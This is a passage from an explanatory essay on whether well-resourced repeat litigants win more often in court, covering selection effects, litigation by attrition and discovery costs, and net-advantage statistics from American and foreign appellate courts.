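The last column leaves out legal costs. Each of the 40 customers has an 80% chance of winning $10,000, so $8,000 is a fair price for the claim. If they settle at that price, the customers as a group receive what the courts would have given them, and the company gains nothing even though its win rate rises from 56% to 80%. If they give up instead, the company saves $320,000 on claims it would mostly have lost. Someone who sees only the judgments cannot tell whether the customers settled or gave up.

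The US Solicitor General's record is also hard to interpret. The office appeals few of the government's defeats. Galanter, citing Robert Scigliano's research, reports that the government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants of all kinds won about two-thirds of theirs. So small a lead is a little surprising given how selective the office is, though the Court chooses most of its own cases and may have screened out other parties' weak appeals. The government had a larger lead when its opponents appealed. In 1964–66 it won 56% of those cases, while parties defending a lower court's judgment generally won only about a third.

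Selection could explain this too, since the government's opponents appealed far more freely and probably brought many poor cases. But Scigliano credited the government's success partly to its agreement with the justices about the law, and partly to its lawyers' skill and reputation. The figures fit all of these explanations.

### Who decides to sue

Selection begins before any settlement talks, when someone decides whether to sue. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber (1996) observe that most people avoid lawsuits. Fewer than one in ten victims of medical malpractice or defective products took legal action. Eisenberg and Farber argue that people differ greatly in how burdensome they find a lawsuit, counting distress and distraction as well as fees.

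Suppose two people each have a claim that would pay $60,000 if it succeeded. One would find a lawsuit miserable and puts its total cost, including the misery, at $20,000. That person sues only if the chance of winning is better than one in three. The other rather enjoys a fight and puts the cost at $6,000, so that person sues if the chance is better than one in ten. The people who sue will include many of the second kind, who have weaker cases on average and are more willing to go to trial. Companies are less able to act on such tastes, because a company that sues for pleasure loses money. Eisenberg and Farber therefore predicted that individual plaintiffs would go to trial more often than corporate ones and win less often.

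Eisenberg and Farber tested this on 218,120 federal suits between parties from different states, filed between 1986 and 1994, excluding personal injury cases. Individual plaintiffs' cases reached trial 4.1% of the time and corporate plaintiffs' cases 3.0%. Individuals won 61% of their judgments and corporations 84%. Some of the gap comes from the kinds of cases they bring, since plaintiffs won 99% of foreclosures but only 28% of product liability tort cases. Individual plaintiffs still did much worse after Eisenberg and Farber adjusted for the type of case.

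Party capability theory would also have predicted much of this. Corporations won over 90% of judgments when they sued individuals, while individuals won only 50% when they sued corporations. Individuals also did worse than corporations as defendants, and a taste for suing cannot easily explain that, because defendants don't choose to be sued. The trial rates offer some support for Eisenberg and Farber's account. After they adjusted for the type of case, the trial rate depended on whether the plaintiff was an individual but not on whether the defendant was. If the cause were that individuals had worse lawyers, one might expect the rate to depend on both. Galanter's theory makes no clear prediction about trial rates, because poor plaintiffs might run out of money and drop their cases before trial, or rich defendants might push cases to trial to exhaust the plaintiffs.

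The win rates themselves may be unreliable, because the court records did not show who had won in almost three-quarters of the cases that ended without a trial verdict.

### Laws and judges that favour one side

A party may also win because the law is on its side. The bank that sues borrowers wins largely because the law requires people to repay loans, and a bank in court for the first time would probably win too. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, add that when the right answer is unclear, judges look to the principles behind the rules. Many of these principles protect property, written contracts and the authority of elected governments. But since the Populist movement of the late nineteenth century, reformers have moved American law towards protecting workers, debtors and consumers, so the law could favour the weaker party in some cases.

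Kritzer (2003), in *The Government Gorilla*, applied this argument to governments, the most successful litigants of all. A government writes the rules for its own disputes and sets up and staffs the courts that hear them. Kritzer thought it "almost too obvious to say" that governments make rules to their own advantage. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, interviewed more than 60 federal appeal judges, some of whom agreed. One said that Congress had written the laws to favour the national government, through burdens of proof and limits on what an appeal court may reconsider. Another pointed to *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Court overruled it in 2024.

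Galanter counted lobbying for better rules among the repeat player's advantages, so he and Kritzer partly agree. But an insurer can't set its own burden of proof, as the government can. If Kritzer is right, studies that group the government with large companies exaggerate how much an ordinary litigant gains from money and experience.

The judges may also prefer certain outcomes. Of the state supreme court judges whom Wheeler and colleagues describe, about a third had been prosecutors, and few judges come from working-class families. But many had won elections and might side with individuals against corporations. Chen, Huang and Lin (2014), in *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, review research that points in both directions. A study of the US Supreme Court over 36 years attributed the success of different kinds of litigant to the justices' changing ideology rather than to the litigants'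 resources. In the Philippines, the supreme court seems to have helped poorer litigants deliberately, to keep the peace and protect its own standing. But Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time*, controlled for the judges' ideology and still found that stronger parties won more US federal appeals.

Chen and colleagues' own study of Taiwan's Supreme Court shows that a court can also cause a selection effect. The court dismissed 61% of the civil appeals in their sample on procedural grounds, without ruling on the merits. It strongly favoured the government when deciding which appeals to hear. Chen and colleagues think this is because the judges, who are career officials, see themselves as part of the government.

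But the state can have a high win rate even when judges are not under pressure. Ramseyer and Rasmusen, in *Why the Japanese Taxpayer Always Loses*, followed the careers of over 300 judges and found no evidence that ruling against the tax office harmed a judge's career. Judges' careers did suffer when a higher court reversed them, which gave them a reason to get the law right whichever side it favoured.

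### When choosing cases is the advantage

Galanter's supporters can accept nearly everything in Priest and Klein's theory and still deny that it refutes him, because he had listed settling bad cases and fighting good ones among the repeat player's advantages. To do this, the company in the invented example needed a hundred cases, enough experience to know which 40 were weak, and enough money to settle those and fight the other 60. The pedestrian has only one claim to settle or fight, and so cannot settle weak claims and fight strong ones. The Solicitor General could let most defeats go partly because, as Scigliano observed, a defeat in a lower court usually matters much less to the government than to other litigants.

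Some evidence suggests that resources affect which cases are fought. Boyd (2015), in *Litigant Status and Trial Court Appeal Mobilization*, studied who appealed after losing a federal civil case between 2000 and 2004. The difference in status between the parties affected whether the loser appealed, and it mattered more when the cost of an appeal weighed more heavily. Businesses had an advantage over individuals in deciding whether to appeal, as earlier research had shown for governments.

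This reply works only if choosing cases leaves the repeat player better off. If the company pays $8,000 for every weak case, its current customers lose nothing, although later customers may suffer if those payments prevented a precedent against the company. To find out whether repeat players gain more than a higher win rate, researchers need to know what happened in the cases that never reached judgment. Independent experts could grade claim files, as they did for Studdert and Mello, and researchers could compare what people with equally good claims received from experienced and inexperienced opponents. Similar payments would suggest that selection had only distorted the win rate. If experienced opponents paid less for equally good claims, their advantage would be real, even if they won only half their trials.

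Verdicts in settled cases provide an even cleaner test. Judges in thirteenth-century England, who had once let private prosecutors settle with the accused, for a brief period took jury verdicts even when the parties had settled. Klerman compared the verdicts from that period and found that the settled cases differed sharply from the ones the parties had fought. The same comparison for modern landlords or insurers would show how many of their losing cases they settle.

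Other comparisons would test the remaining explanations. If a new lender and an experienced one win equally often under the same statute with equally good paperwork, the law probably explains their success. If two judges receive similar cases and one rules for the government far more often, the judges' preferences affect the outcomes. If litigants are assigned lawyers at random, the parties' own choices cannot explain a difference in outcomes between those who got a lawyer and those who did not.

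The customers who give up are the hardest to study because, as with New York's abandoned claims, the records do not show whether their claims were good.

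## The view that money wins by exhausting the opponent

In the invented example, the company saved $320,000 without having to win a case, because 40 customers with mostly good claims gave up. Attrition means winning this way, by making a dispute too long or too expensive for the other side to continue. It requires neither a persuasive argument nor a careful choice of cases. A fair judge offers little protection, because the weaker side stops before the judge decides. Economists have studied attrition mostly with models, and modest changes in the models' assumptions can reverse who benefits.

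### What spending buys at trial

Money can also help a party persuade the judge, and the economists' usual model of a trial covers only that effect. Suppose a small supplier sues a manufacturer for $300,000 over parts it delivered. Let m be the strength of the supplier's case, from 0 to 1, and let x and y be what the supplier and the manufacturer spend on lawyers and experts. In the simplest form of the model, the supplier's chance of winning is

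mx / (mx + (1 − m)y)

If both sides spend the same amount, the spending cancels out and the chance of winning is m. A supplier with a strong case, say m = 0.8, then wins 80% of the time. If the manufacturer spends four times as much as the supplier, the supplier's chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), which is 50%.

The formula is a special case of an example in Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, where the judge finds for the side that seems stronger, which depends on the merits, each side's arguments and some luck. But nobody knows how much effort affects the outcome. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, consider a result just if the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and find that whether this happens depends on how decisive effort is compared with the truth. Raising x and y to a power shows why. If the power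 is one half, the supplier who is outspent four to one still wins 67% of the time, but if the power is two, the supplier wins 20% of the time.

Each side keeps buying lawyers' time until the last dollar adds only a dollar to what it expects to gain or save. Suppose another $1,000 of work would shift the result by half a percentage point. That is worth $1,500 to a supplier with $300,000 at stake, but $6,000 to a manufacturer with $1.2 million at stake, so the manufacturer goes on spending after the supplier has stopped. If A is the supplier's stake and B the manufacturer's, the two sides stop where

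A × m(1 − m)y / (mx + (1 − m)y)² = 1

B × m(1 − m)x / (mx + (1 − m)y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x / y = A / B, so a side with four times as much at stake spends four times as much, whether its case is good or bad. If a party's effort is also cheaper, the same steps show that it gets proportionally more effort for its money.

A repeat player's other cases can raise its stake or lower its costs. Suppose three other suppliers have the same contract and will each claim $300,000 if the manufacturer loses, so its stake is $1.2 million. Or suppose the manufacturer has fought over this contract before and can reuse its research, as Macaulay's car manufacturers reused their briefs, so that each hour of useful work costs it a quarter of what the supplier pays.

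| | Supplier spends | Manufacturer spends | Supplier's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes and equal costs | $48,000 | $48,000 | 80% |
| Manufacturer has four times as much at stake | $75,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| Equal stakes, but the manufacturer's work costs it a quarter as much | $75,000 | $75,000 | 50% |

In the last row the legal bills are identical, so anyone who measured inequality by comparing bills would miss the advantage completely.

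Katz's model leaves out settlement, but a larger stake is also a reason to settle, as in Priest and Klein's theory. In the second row, a trial costs the manufacturer $900,000 on average, including its fees, so it has reason to fight mainly if the other suppliers would hear about a payment and want the same.

Katz showed under fairly general assumptions that raising a party's costs, or lowering its stake, always reduces its chance of winning, and presented this as formal support for Galanter. The proof matters because spending can backfire by provoking the other side to spend more. In Katz's model, each side's effort is worth most when the case is close, so spending by the likely loser provokes the opponent, while spending by the likely winner discourages it. Lawyers, by contrast, tend to think that spending always provokes the opponent.

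The example with equal stakes shows how hard it would be for the manufacturer to scare the supplier off simply by outspending it. If the manufacturer raises its spending from $48,000 to $60,000, the supplier's best reply is to raise its own to about $52,000. The supplier begins to cut back only when the manufacturer spends more than $300,000, and the manufacturer would have to spend $1.2 million, four times the claim, before the supplier's best reply was to spend nothing. If attrition works, it must usually work by some cheaper means than outspending the opponent.

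### When one side has to stop

Litigants often can't cut back their efforts as freely as the contest model assumes, because a party that ignores a motion to dismiss or a court order to produce documents may lose the case. Staying in the dispute has a minimum cost, which the opponent can raise. *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) therefore treats the plaintiff's decision to sue and the defendant's decision to resist as part of the contest.

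The supplier has an 80% chance of winning $300,000, so its claim is worth $240,000 on average. If taking the case to its end costs $60,000, the supplier gains $180,000 on average by pursuing it. If it costs $250,000, the supplier loses $10,000 on average, and a sensible supplier gives up. The manufacturer can therefore defeat the claim by making the case more expensive, without reducing the supplier's chance of winning.

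The middle column of the table also shows the lowest settlement that a supplier paying its own lawyers would accept. The last column is for a lawyer who is paid a third of any winnings and so expects a fee of $80,000, ignoring out-of-pocket expenses.

| Cost of seeing the case through | Value to a supplier who pays by the hour | Value to a lawyer working for a third |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |
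| $150,000 | $90,000 | −$70,000 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | −$120,000 |
| $250,000 | −$10,000 | −$170,000 |

So attrition can succeed even when nobody gives up. If pursuing a $240,000 claim would cost the supplier $200,000, it might accept $50,000, and the case would appear in the records as an ordinary settlement. A contingent fee doesn't solve this, because the lawyer would want to stop once the work costs more than $80,000, long before a client with enough money would.

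Many suppliers can't afford to take a case to judgment. A supplier with $100,000 cannot fight a case that costs $150,000, even though doing so would be worth $90,000, unless someone lends it the rest or a lawyer works for a share of what it wins. If it knows its money will run out before judgment, it has little reason to spend any, except in the hope that the manufacturer doesn't know its limit and will settle first.

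A claimant deciding whether to continue should ignore money already spent. A supplier that has paid $150,000 of an expected $250,000 should carry on if it can, because the remaining $100,000 buys an 80% chance of $300,000. A defendant who reveals the cost gradually may therefore fail to drive the claimant out. To make a claimant with enough money quit, the defendant has to make the remaining costs look larger than the claim is worth, which is easier at the start.

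If the manufacturer must spend $400,000 to wear the supplier down, it spends $160,000 more than the claim is worth. But if a second supplier with an equally good claim sees this and doesn't sue, the manufacturer comes out $80,000 ahead. A one-shotter can't recover its costs this way. Tobacco companies and IBM became the best-known examples of defendants accused of fighting on this scale.

A defendant may not even need a reputation to win this way. *Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007) considers a claim worth 200 (in thousands of dollars, say). The defendant has a possible defence that would cut the claim's value by 100 but cost each side 140 to argue. If the whole cost came at once, the plaintiff could ignore the threat, because the defendant would not spend 140 to save 100. But if the cost comes in two stages of 70, a defendant who has completed the first stage will spend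 another 70 to save 100. The plaintiff can then expect only the remaining 100 minus its own cost of 70, so the defendant can settle for 30. The first stage is therefore also worthwhile for the defendant, since spending 70 reduces the payment from 200 to 30. The plaintiff sees that it would have to spend 70 to get 30, and drops the claim. A claim worth 300 would survive, but settle for only 60.

The result depends on the defence having some merit. If the defence couldn't reduce the judgment at all, the defendant would have no reason to pay for the second stage, and the threat would not be credible. The result also assumes that the defendant can answer any offer from the plaintiff with the smallest sum that makes going on pointless, an assumption Schwartz and Wickelgren defend at length.

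### Demands that cost more to answer than to make

A filing or demand works as a weapon of attrition when it costs less to make than to answer. A two-page request for every email about a product since 2015 can fit this definition, even if the sender has a good reason for wanting the emails. A long contract doesn't fit it just because it is complicated, and neither does an expert report that costs both sides $50,000.

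American discovery makes such demands possible partly because whoever answers a demand is presumed to pay for answering it. The Supreme Court stated that presumption in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978). Judges can order otherwise, but according to Elliott (2018), in *How We Got Here*, they almost never do. Elliott traces the problem to the photocopier. A judge who had been an antitrust lawyer in the 1960s told him that lawyers in even a complex case would once have sent out only four or five documents for copying. Until 1970 a party also needed the court's permission, and a good reason, to demand documents at all.

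John Setear, whose 1989 article Elliott quotes, distinguished the informational benefits of a discovery request, which come from what the answer reveals, from its impositional benefits, which come from the expense of answering. Most requests presumably offer some of both. In *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, Cooter and Rubinfeld define misuse as discovery that costs the two sides together more than it adds to the value of the requesting party's case, and abuse as misuse that the requesting party knows is misuse. Because that party pays only part of the cost, it will keep making requests past the point of misuse even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone.

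A party's ability to exhaust its opponent depends on its budget and on the ratio of the cost of answering a demand to the cost of making it. At a ratio of 20, a party with $10,000 to spend can impose $200,000 of costs. To exhaust an opponent who doesn't retaliate, these costs must exceed what the opponent can or will spend. A poor party can therefore exhaust a rich one if the ratio is high enough.

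The outcome changes when both sides can impose costs on each other. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer both have large archives, and every demand for records costs $1,000 to make and $20,000 to answer. If each makes one demand, both spend $21,000. Neither gains an advantage from the exchange, so the side with less money, or less at stake, stops first. Now suppose the supplier is a small workshop with so few records that answering a demand costs it only $3,000. Each exchange then costs the workshop $4,000 and the manufacturer $21,000. With $100,000, the workshop could last for 25 exchanges, by which time the manufacturer would have spent $525,000. A manufacturer that cared only about this claim would much rather settle.

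Having few documents is thus a real protection for the workshop, but its lawyer must still spend time on motions. The manufacturer can also answer a demand with far more documents than the workshop asked for, and the workshop would then have to pay someone to read them all. Elliott cites Robert Bone's warning that rules requiring wider disclosure might lead parties to produce too many documents and hide the important ones among them.

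A discovery demand can also change a settlement without anyone having to answer it. Cooter and Rubinfeld assume that the parties split the savings from settling equally, so a plaintiff who threatens a demand raises the settlement by half the difference between what the demand would cost the defendant and what it would cost the plaintiff. If the workshop can credibly threaten a demand that would cost it $1,000 and the manufacturer $20,000, it gains $9,500. A defendant can lower the settlement in the same way.

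Katz thought the threat generally wasn't credible, because once the opponent had reacted as the sender hoped, the sender would do better to stop. Cooter and Rubinfeld agreed that the sender needs something more to make the threat credible, such as a way to commit itself or a reputation for toughness from earlier disputes. Katz considered keeping a lawyer on retainer a form of commitment, and thought parties able to do this would have the advantage. This favours repeat players. The workshop may have the stronger threat, but the manufacturer is more likely to convince an opponent that it will keep carrying out its own. A claimant's lawyer known for never backing down can give the workshop some of that credibility.

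Setear compared discovery to nuclear deterrence. Two companies with vast archives might limit their demands for documents because each fears demands in return, although each is also tempted to send one more than the other. The comparison works less well between a company and an injured pedestrian, whose medical file is quick to copy and who therefore has less to fear from the company's demands.

Discovery can be expensive even when neither side is trying to exhaust the other. Elliott, again drawing on Bone, points out that lawyers who bill by the hour may ask for too much discovery, or resist too little of it, because more discovery increases their fees. But in a survey described by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, 73% of federal judges and 64% of state judges blamed significant excess costs on lawyers who use discovery to intimidate opponents or raise the stakes. The figures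 don't show which side's lawyers did this.

### Suits brought for their settlement value

Many critics of American discovery think its abuse usually hurts defendants. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeal judge, argued in *Discovery as Abuse* (1989) that parties make demands meant to impose costs because this improves their bargaining position. He thought judges can't stop them, because these demands look just like legitimate ones and the party making a demand always knows better than the judge which kind it is. He therefore wanted the requesting party, rather than the responding party, to pay the costs automatically. Anyone with few documents of their own, such as a customer suing a monopolist, would be well placed to abuse the present rule. But Easterbrook thought the abuse was "practiced in big-stakes cases between substantial litigants," with expensive lawyers on both sides, and he didn't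 mainly blame poor plaintiffs.

*A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) replies that the party complaining of abuse may be the one with something to hide. A company that knows its files contain a damaging memo has a reason to call a fair request abusive, so courts should generally distrust what parties say about their opponents' requests. This is consistent with Easterbrook's point that judges can't tell fair requests from abusive ones, but it means they can err by blocking a fair request as well as by allowing an abusive one.

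Defending a claim can cost so much that its merits matter little. Elliott cites a 2005 study by Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise, who estimated that an employer pays $4,000 to $10,000 to defend a discrimination charge before the federal agency that handles them, at least $75,000 to reach summary judgment and at least $125,000 for a trial. They concluded that it almost always makes sense to settle for $4,000, even if the claim is worthless. Elliott also reports that a General Electric executive said discovery costs drove 90% of the company's settlement decisions, though large defendants have an obvious interest in cheaper discovery. Elliott claims that up to 90% of the money paid in asbestos cases went to people who weren't sick, but the passages he quotes in support show only that most claimants had no symptoms, not how much money they received.

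Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, review several explanations of why defendants settle with plaintiffs who would never go to trial, instead of refusing to pay. The simplest, which Rosenberg and Shavell proposed in 1985, is that the defendant has to spend money first. If filing a suit costs almost nothing, and a defendant who doesn't respond loses by default, a defendant facing $10,000 in initial costs will pay up to that amount to avoid them, even knowing that the plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant fought it. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, accepted the logic but thought that in many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff must spend something too.

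*A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk 1996) argues that a plaintiff can credibly threaten to sue even when litigation would cost more than the claim is worth, because the costs arrive in stages. For example, a claim might be worth 100 and cost each side 140 to fight. A plaintiff who had to pay the 140 all at once would not sue. But if the costs come in two stages of 70, a plaintiff who has paid for the first will pay another 70 to win 100. At that point the plaintiff would accept as little as 30 to settle, and the defendant would pay up to 170 to avoid the remaining costs and the expected judgment. Bebchuk assumes that one side, chosen at random, makes a final offer, so the average settlement is 100. Since this is more than the 70 needed to get that far, the original threat is credible.

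Schwartz and Wickelgren developed their argument about defendants in reply to this example. If the defendant can answer every demand with 30, the plaintiff never gets more than 30, so the first 70 isn't worth spending and the weak suit fails. In their view, staged costs help defendants with weak defences but not plaintiffs with weak claims. The disagreement is about who keeps the savings when a case settles, not about the merits or the parties' wealth. Real negotiations do allow counter-offers, as Schwartz and Wickelgren say, but their model leaves out the possibility that a plaintiff with a reputation to protect might refuse 30 on principle. *Sinking Costs to Force or Deter Settlement* (Hubbard, 2016) also finds that plaintiffs and defendants differ sharply in how well they can use early spending, on retainers or detailed pleadings, to obtain or prevent such settlements.

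Another explanation is that a suit can be worth starting even when committing to finish it would lose money on average. Suppose discovery would cost a claimant $30,000 and has a 10% chance of uncovering a document that guarantees a $500,000 judgment. Obtaining the judgment would then take another $50,000 of work. Without the document, the claim is worthless. A claimant who committed to spending the full $80,000 in advance would lose money on average, but one who quits if discovery doesn't uncover the document gains $15,000 on average. The defendant may see this as abuse in the nine cases out of ten where nothing is found, but people with hidden injuries also use discovery to find out who caused them.

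In Bebchuk's 1987 explanation, plaintiffs can win settlements by bluffing because the defendant can't tell who would go to trial. Suppose ten people bring claims that look identical. Seven would go to trial, where each would expect to win $50,000 and each side would spend $20,000. The other three are bluffing and would drop their claims if refused. Refusing everyone would cost the defendant $70,000 for each of seven trials, or $490,000. Offering everyone $30,000, the least that the seven would accept, would cost $300,000, so the defendant pays all ten. If six of the ten were bluffing, refusing everyone would cost only $280,000, so the defendant would refuse. The bluffers would get nothing, and the four people with sound claims would have to go to trial.

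In Bebchuk's full model, where claims vary in value, weak suits likewise lower the settlement offers made to people with good claims and cause more of those people to go to trial. A one-shotter with a good claim can therefore be worse off because other people brought weak ones. Discovery can reduce this problem by letting the defendant find out which claims are sound, but a claimant with little money then has to pay to answer the defendant's requests.

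## How much more often do repeat players win?

In most courts researchers have studied, governments win more often than businesses, which win more often than individuals. The gap varies widely. Across a century of cases in American state supreme courts, the stronger party's advantage was about 5 percentage points, while the US government's advantage over individuals in the federal courts of appeals was about 35 points. Nearly all of these figures come from appeals, because appeal courts publish opinions that name the parties and give the result. Galanter was writing mainly about trial courts, where the evidence is thinner and harder to interpret.

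### Correcting for the habit of affirming

Appeal courts usually affirm, meaning they leave the lower court's decision in place. In the federal appeals from 1925 to 1988 that Songer, Sheehan and Haire analysed in *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time*, the courts affirmed 72% of decisions. Appeal judges are supposed to defer to trial judges and juries unless they find a serious legal error. People also bring appeals they expect to lose. A prisoner facing ten more years may sensibly appeal with a one-in-ten chance of winning, and a company that owes money may appeal just to delay payment.

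A plain win rate is misleading when courts affirm most decisions and one side is usually defending them. Suppose a government and its citizens are equally good at litigation, and the court affirms 72% of decisions whoever appeals. Citizens bring 90 of every 100 appeals and the government brings 10. The government successfully defends about 65 of the 90 and wins about 3 of its own 10, so it wins 68% of the time despite being no better at litigation.

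Wheeler and colleagues therefore devised a measure called net advantage, which most later studies have adopted:

net advantage = a party type's success rate when it appeals − its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it

In the invented example, the net advantage is 28% − 28%, or zero. Between 1925 and 1988, the US government actually won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, and its opponents won 25.7% of the appeals they brought against it, a net advantage of 25.6 points. Individuals won 26.1% of their appeals, and their opponents won 38.7% of the appeals they brought against them, a net advantage of −12.6 points.

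These numbers can look larger than they are. If two sides each bring half of the appeals between them, the stronger side's overall win rate is 50% plus half its net advantage. A net advantage of 5 points therefore means winning about 52.5% of appeals, and one of 35 points means winning about 67.5%.

Net advantage also depends on whom a party usually faces. Between 1937 and 1945, businesses had a slightly worse net advantage than individuals in the federal courts of appeals (−6.1 against −5.1), but when the two faced each other, businesses had an advantage of 33.6 points. Their overall figure was lower because they faced governments more often than individuals did. Comparisons between particular pairs of opponents are therefore more informative than a party type's overall net advantage. Neither measure corrects for the selection effect, because a party that appeals only its strongest cases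 will also have a higher net advantage.

### A small advantage in state supreme courts

Wheeler and colleagues sampled 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts, which they chose to represent different regions and kinds of economy. They picked 18 opinions at random from each court for every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. Law students read each one and recorded who the parties were and who won. After the researchers removed cases with unclear parties or results, about 5,300 were left.

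The opinions rarely included the parties' wealth, so the researchers sorted parties into types and assumed which type was usually stronger. They ranked individuals lowest, then small businesses run by their owners, then larger business organisations. They ranked a government above a business of about the same size. The stronger party won 42.0% of the appeals it brought, and the weaker party won 36.8%. This net advantage of 5.2 points was too consistent to be probably due to chance, but it was small considering how different the parties were.

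The table compares their results for particular opponents with those for the federal courts of appeals.

| Stronger party and weaker party | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | US courts of appeals, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Business against individual | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| State or local government against individual | +8.4 | +19.5 |
| State or local government against business | +6.9 | +21.2 |
| US government against individual | not measured | +34.5 |
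| US government against business | not measured | +21.9 |
| US government against state or local government | not measured | +16.9 |

The first column counts only state and large-city governments, and only larger businesses. Small-town governments did 2.2 points worse than individuals when the two faced each other.

Large businesses had only a slight advantage over individuals, which fits poorly with party capability theory. Wheeler and colleagues then narrowed the group to railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, which were more likely to be rich and often in court. These had a net advantage of 5.2 points over individuals and 13.3 points over other businesses. The larger advantage over other businesses is surprising, because they should have been harder to beat than individuals. Judges may have had some sympathy for individuals, which would have made up for part of their disadvantage.

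The advantage was larger in relationships where one side is nearly always the stronger. Landlords won 51% of their appeals against tenants, while tenants won 32% of theirs, a net advantage of 19.2 points, although there were only 47 appeals on each side. Employers had a 12.2-point advantage over employees in employment disputes. Creditors had a 9.4-point advantage over debtors, based on 610 appeals. In workplace accident cases, employers had a 12.7-point advantage under the old injury law, which was hard on workers, but only a 2.4-point advantage under the workers' compensation schemes that replaced it. The change in the law seems to have removed most of the gap in these cases.

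In disputes between private parties, the stronger party's net advantage fell from 6.3 points in the late nineteenth century to 1.8 points after 1940. But governments won more often over time. Their success rate rose from 49% before 1900 to 67% after 1940 in civil cases, and from 47% to 68% in criminal cases. Most of this increase came early in the twentieth century, when governments were hiring more professional staff and courts were becoming less willing to overturn decisions over harmless errors.

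Wheeler and colleagues saw two reasonable ways to read these results. Individuals won almost half the time, which should surprise anyone who expects the powerful to control the courts. But the stronger side also came out slightly ahead in many different comparisons, more consistently than one would expect if courts were neutral. Even their best statistical models left about 80% of the variation in results unexplained, so knowing who the parties were didn't help much in predicting who would win a particular appeal.

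### A larger advantage in federal appeals

In 1992, Songer and Sheehan reported a much bigger gap in the 1986 decisions of three of the twelve federal appeal circuits. Businesses had a net advantage of nearly 20 points over individuals, and the US government had a net advantage of more than 40 points over businesses. Unlike most researchers, they included unpublished decisions, which tend to be routine.

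One year in three circuits might have been unusual, so *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time* extended the work to a random sample of published decisions from every circuit over 64 years. The gaps were smaller than in 1986 but followed the same order, and they persisted through large changes in the law and in the judges. Across five periods, from the pro-business courts of the 1920s to the more conservative courts of the 1970s and 1980s, the weaker party came out ahead in only one pairing in one period. That was in the 1960s, when individuals had a net advantage of 6.4 points over businesses. Congress and the Supreme Court were then expanding individual rights, which may have helped.

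The US government's record comes partly from criminal appeals. Convicted people often appeal with little to lose, sometimes at public expense, and many of their arguments are weak. The government's net advantage over individuals was 43.2 points in criminal cases, compared with 26.7 in civil cases. The gap was wider for state and local governments, whose advantage was 34.3 points in criminal cases and 11.1 in civil cases. The civil figures are the better guide to what happens when someone sues an agency over a pension or an injury.

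The gap is larger in the federal courts of appeals than in state supreme courts, possibly because, as Songer, Sheehan and Haire point out, the courts of appeals must hear every appeal within their jurisdiction. Many of these appeals are routine, and busy judges may rely on the parties to identify the issues, which gives the better-prepared side more influence. A court that can choose its cases will hear more of the hard ones, where the judges' own views matter more. This explanation is plausible, although most of the state supreme courts in the earlier study also had to accept most appeals.

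### Courts that do not fit the pattern

*Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time* also collected net advantage figures from earlier studies of other courts. The table combines them with the paper's own results for the courts of appeals.

| Party type | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | US courts of appeals, 1925–1988 | US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | Supreme Court of Canada, 1949–1992 | Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 |
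|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | not measured | +25.6 | +35.9 | +20.4 | −10.8 (all governments) |
| State or provincial government | +11.8 (includes large cities) | +15.6 (includes local) | +11.2 | +3.7 | not separated |
| Big business | +6.4 | not separated | −19.3 | +15.0 | not separated |
| Business | +3.1 | −2.8 | −11.9 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 | −17.4 | −9.6 | +13.7 |

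The theory fits Canada and the English Court of Appeal fairly well. In the Court of Appeal, Burton Atkins found that governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Early studies of the highest courts in India and South Africa found a similar order.

Sheehan, Mishler and Songer studied 36 years of US Supreme Court decisions. The national government did very well, but big business did slightly worse than individuals, and poor people had a net advantage over state governments. The researchers attributed the results to the justices' changing ideology. Poor people did better when the court was liberal, and businesses did best when it was conservative. Businesses' money and experience presumably didn't change with each new justice, so they can't explain these swings.

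The Philippine figures, from a study by Stacia Haynie, completely reverse the usual order, as one would expect if the court was deliberately helping poorer litigants. Yoav Dotan found that stronger parties in Israel's High Court of Justice were no more successful than weaker ones once the weaker ones had lawyers. He thought the judges' ideology and concern for the court's independence could offset the weaker parties' usual disadvantages. These exceptions show that a court's own aims can outweigh the parties' resources.

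### Testing the government and ideology explanations

The success of stronger parties might have little to do with how well they litigate. As Kritzer argued, a government makes many of the rules for its own disputes, and judges may prefer certain kinds of litigant.

Wheeler and colleagues had no data on the judges' views, so they tested these explanations indirectly. If the law or the judges favoured governments in general, small towns should have benefited as well as states and big cities. But small towns had no advantage over individuals, and they lost to the larger governments by 23.2 points, although that figure rests on only 34 appeals. If the law or the judges favoured business, small firms should have done well, but they lost to larger ones by 16.3 points. Laws rarely distinguish between firms by size, and many of the judges had come from small-town practices and county courthouses.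 Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the larger organisations were probably better at litigation.

This argument is stronger for companies than for the US government, because federal judges often had to defer to federal agencies' expertise, and no similar rule protected a large company from a small one.

*Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time* used 8,334 appeals to test whether judges' politics explained the advantage of stronger parties. It ranked parties on four levels, from individuals through businesses and state governments to the US government. It then estimated how each step up affected the odds of a successful appeal, holding constant whether the case was criminal and whether the judges' party affiliation made them likely to favour the appellant. Each step up in the appellant's rank raised the odds of success by 39%, and each step up in the opponent's rank lowered them by 10%. A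 sympathetic majority of judges raised the odds by 61%. Politics therefore mattered a good deal, but stronger parties still had an advantage after accounting for it.

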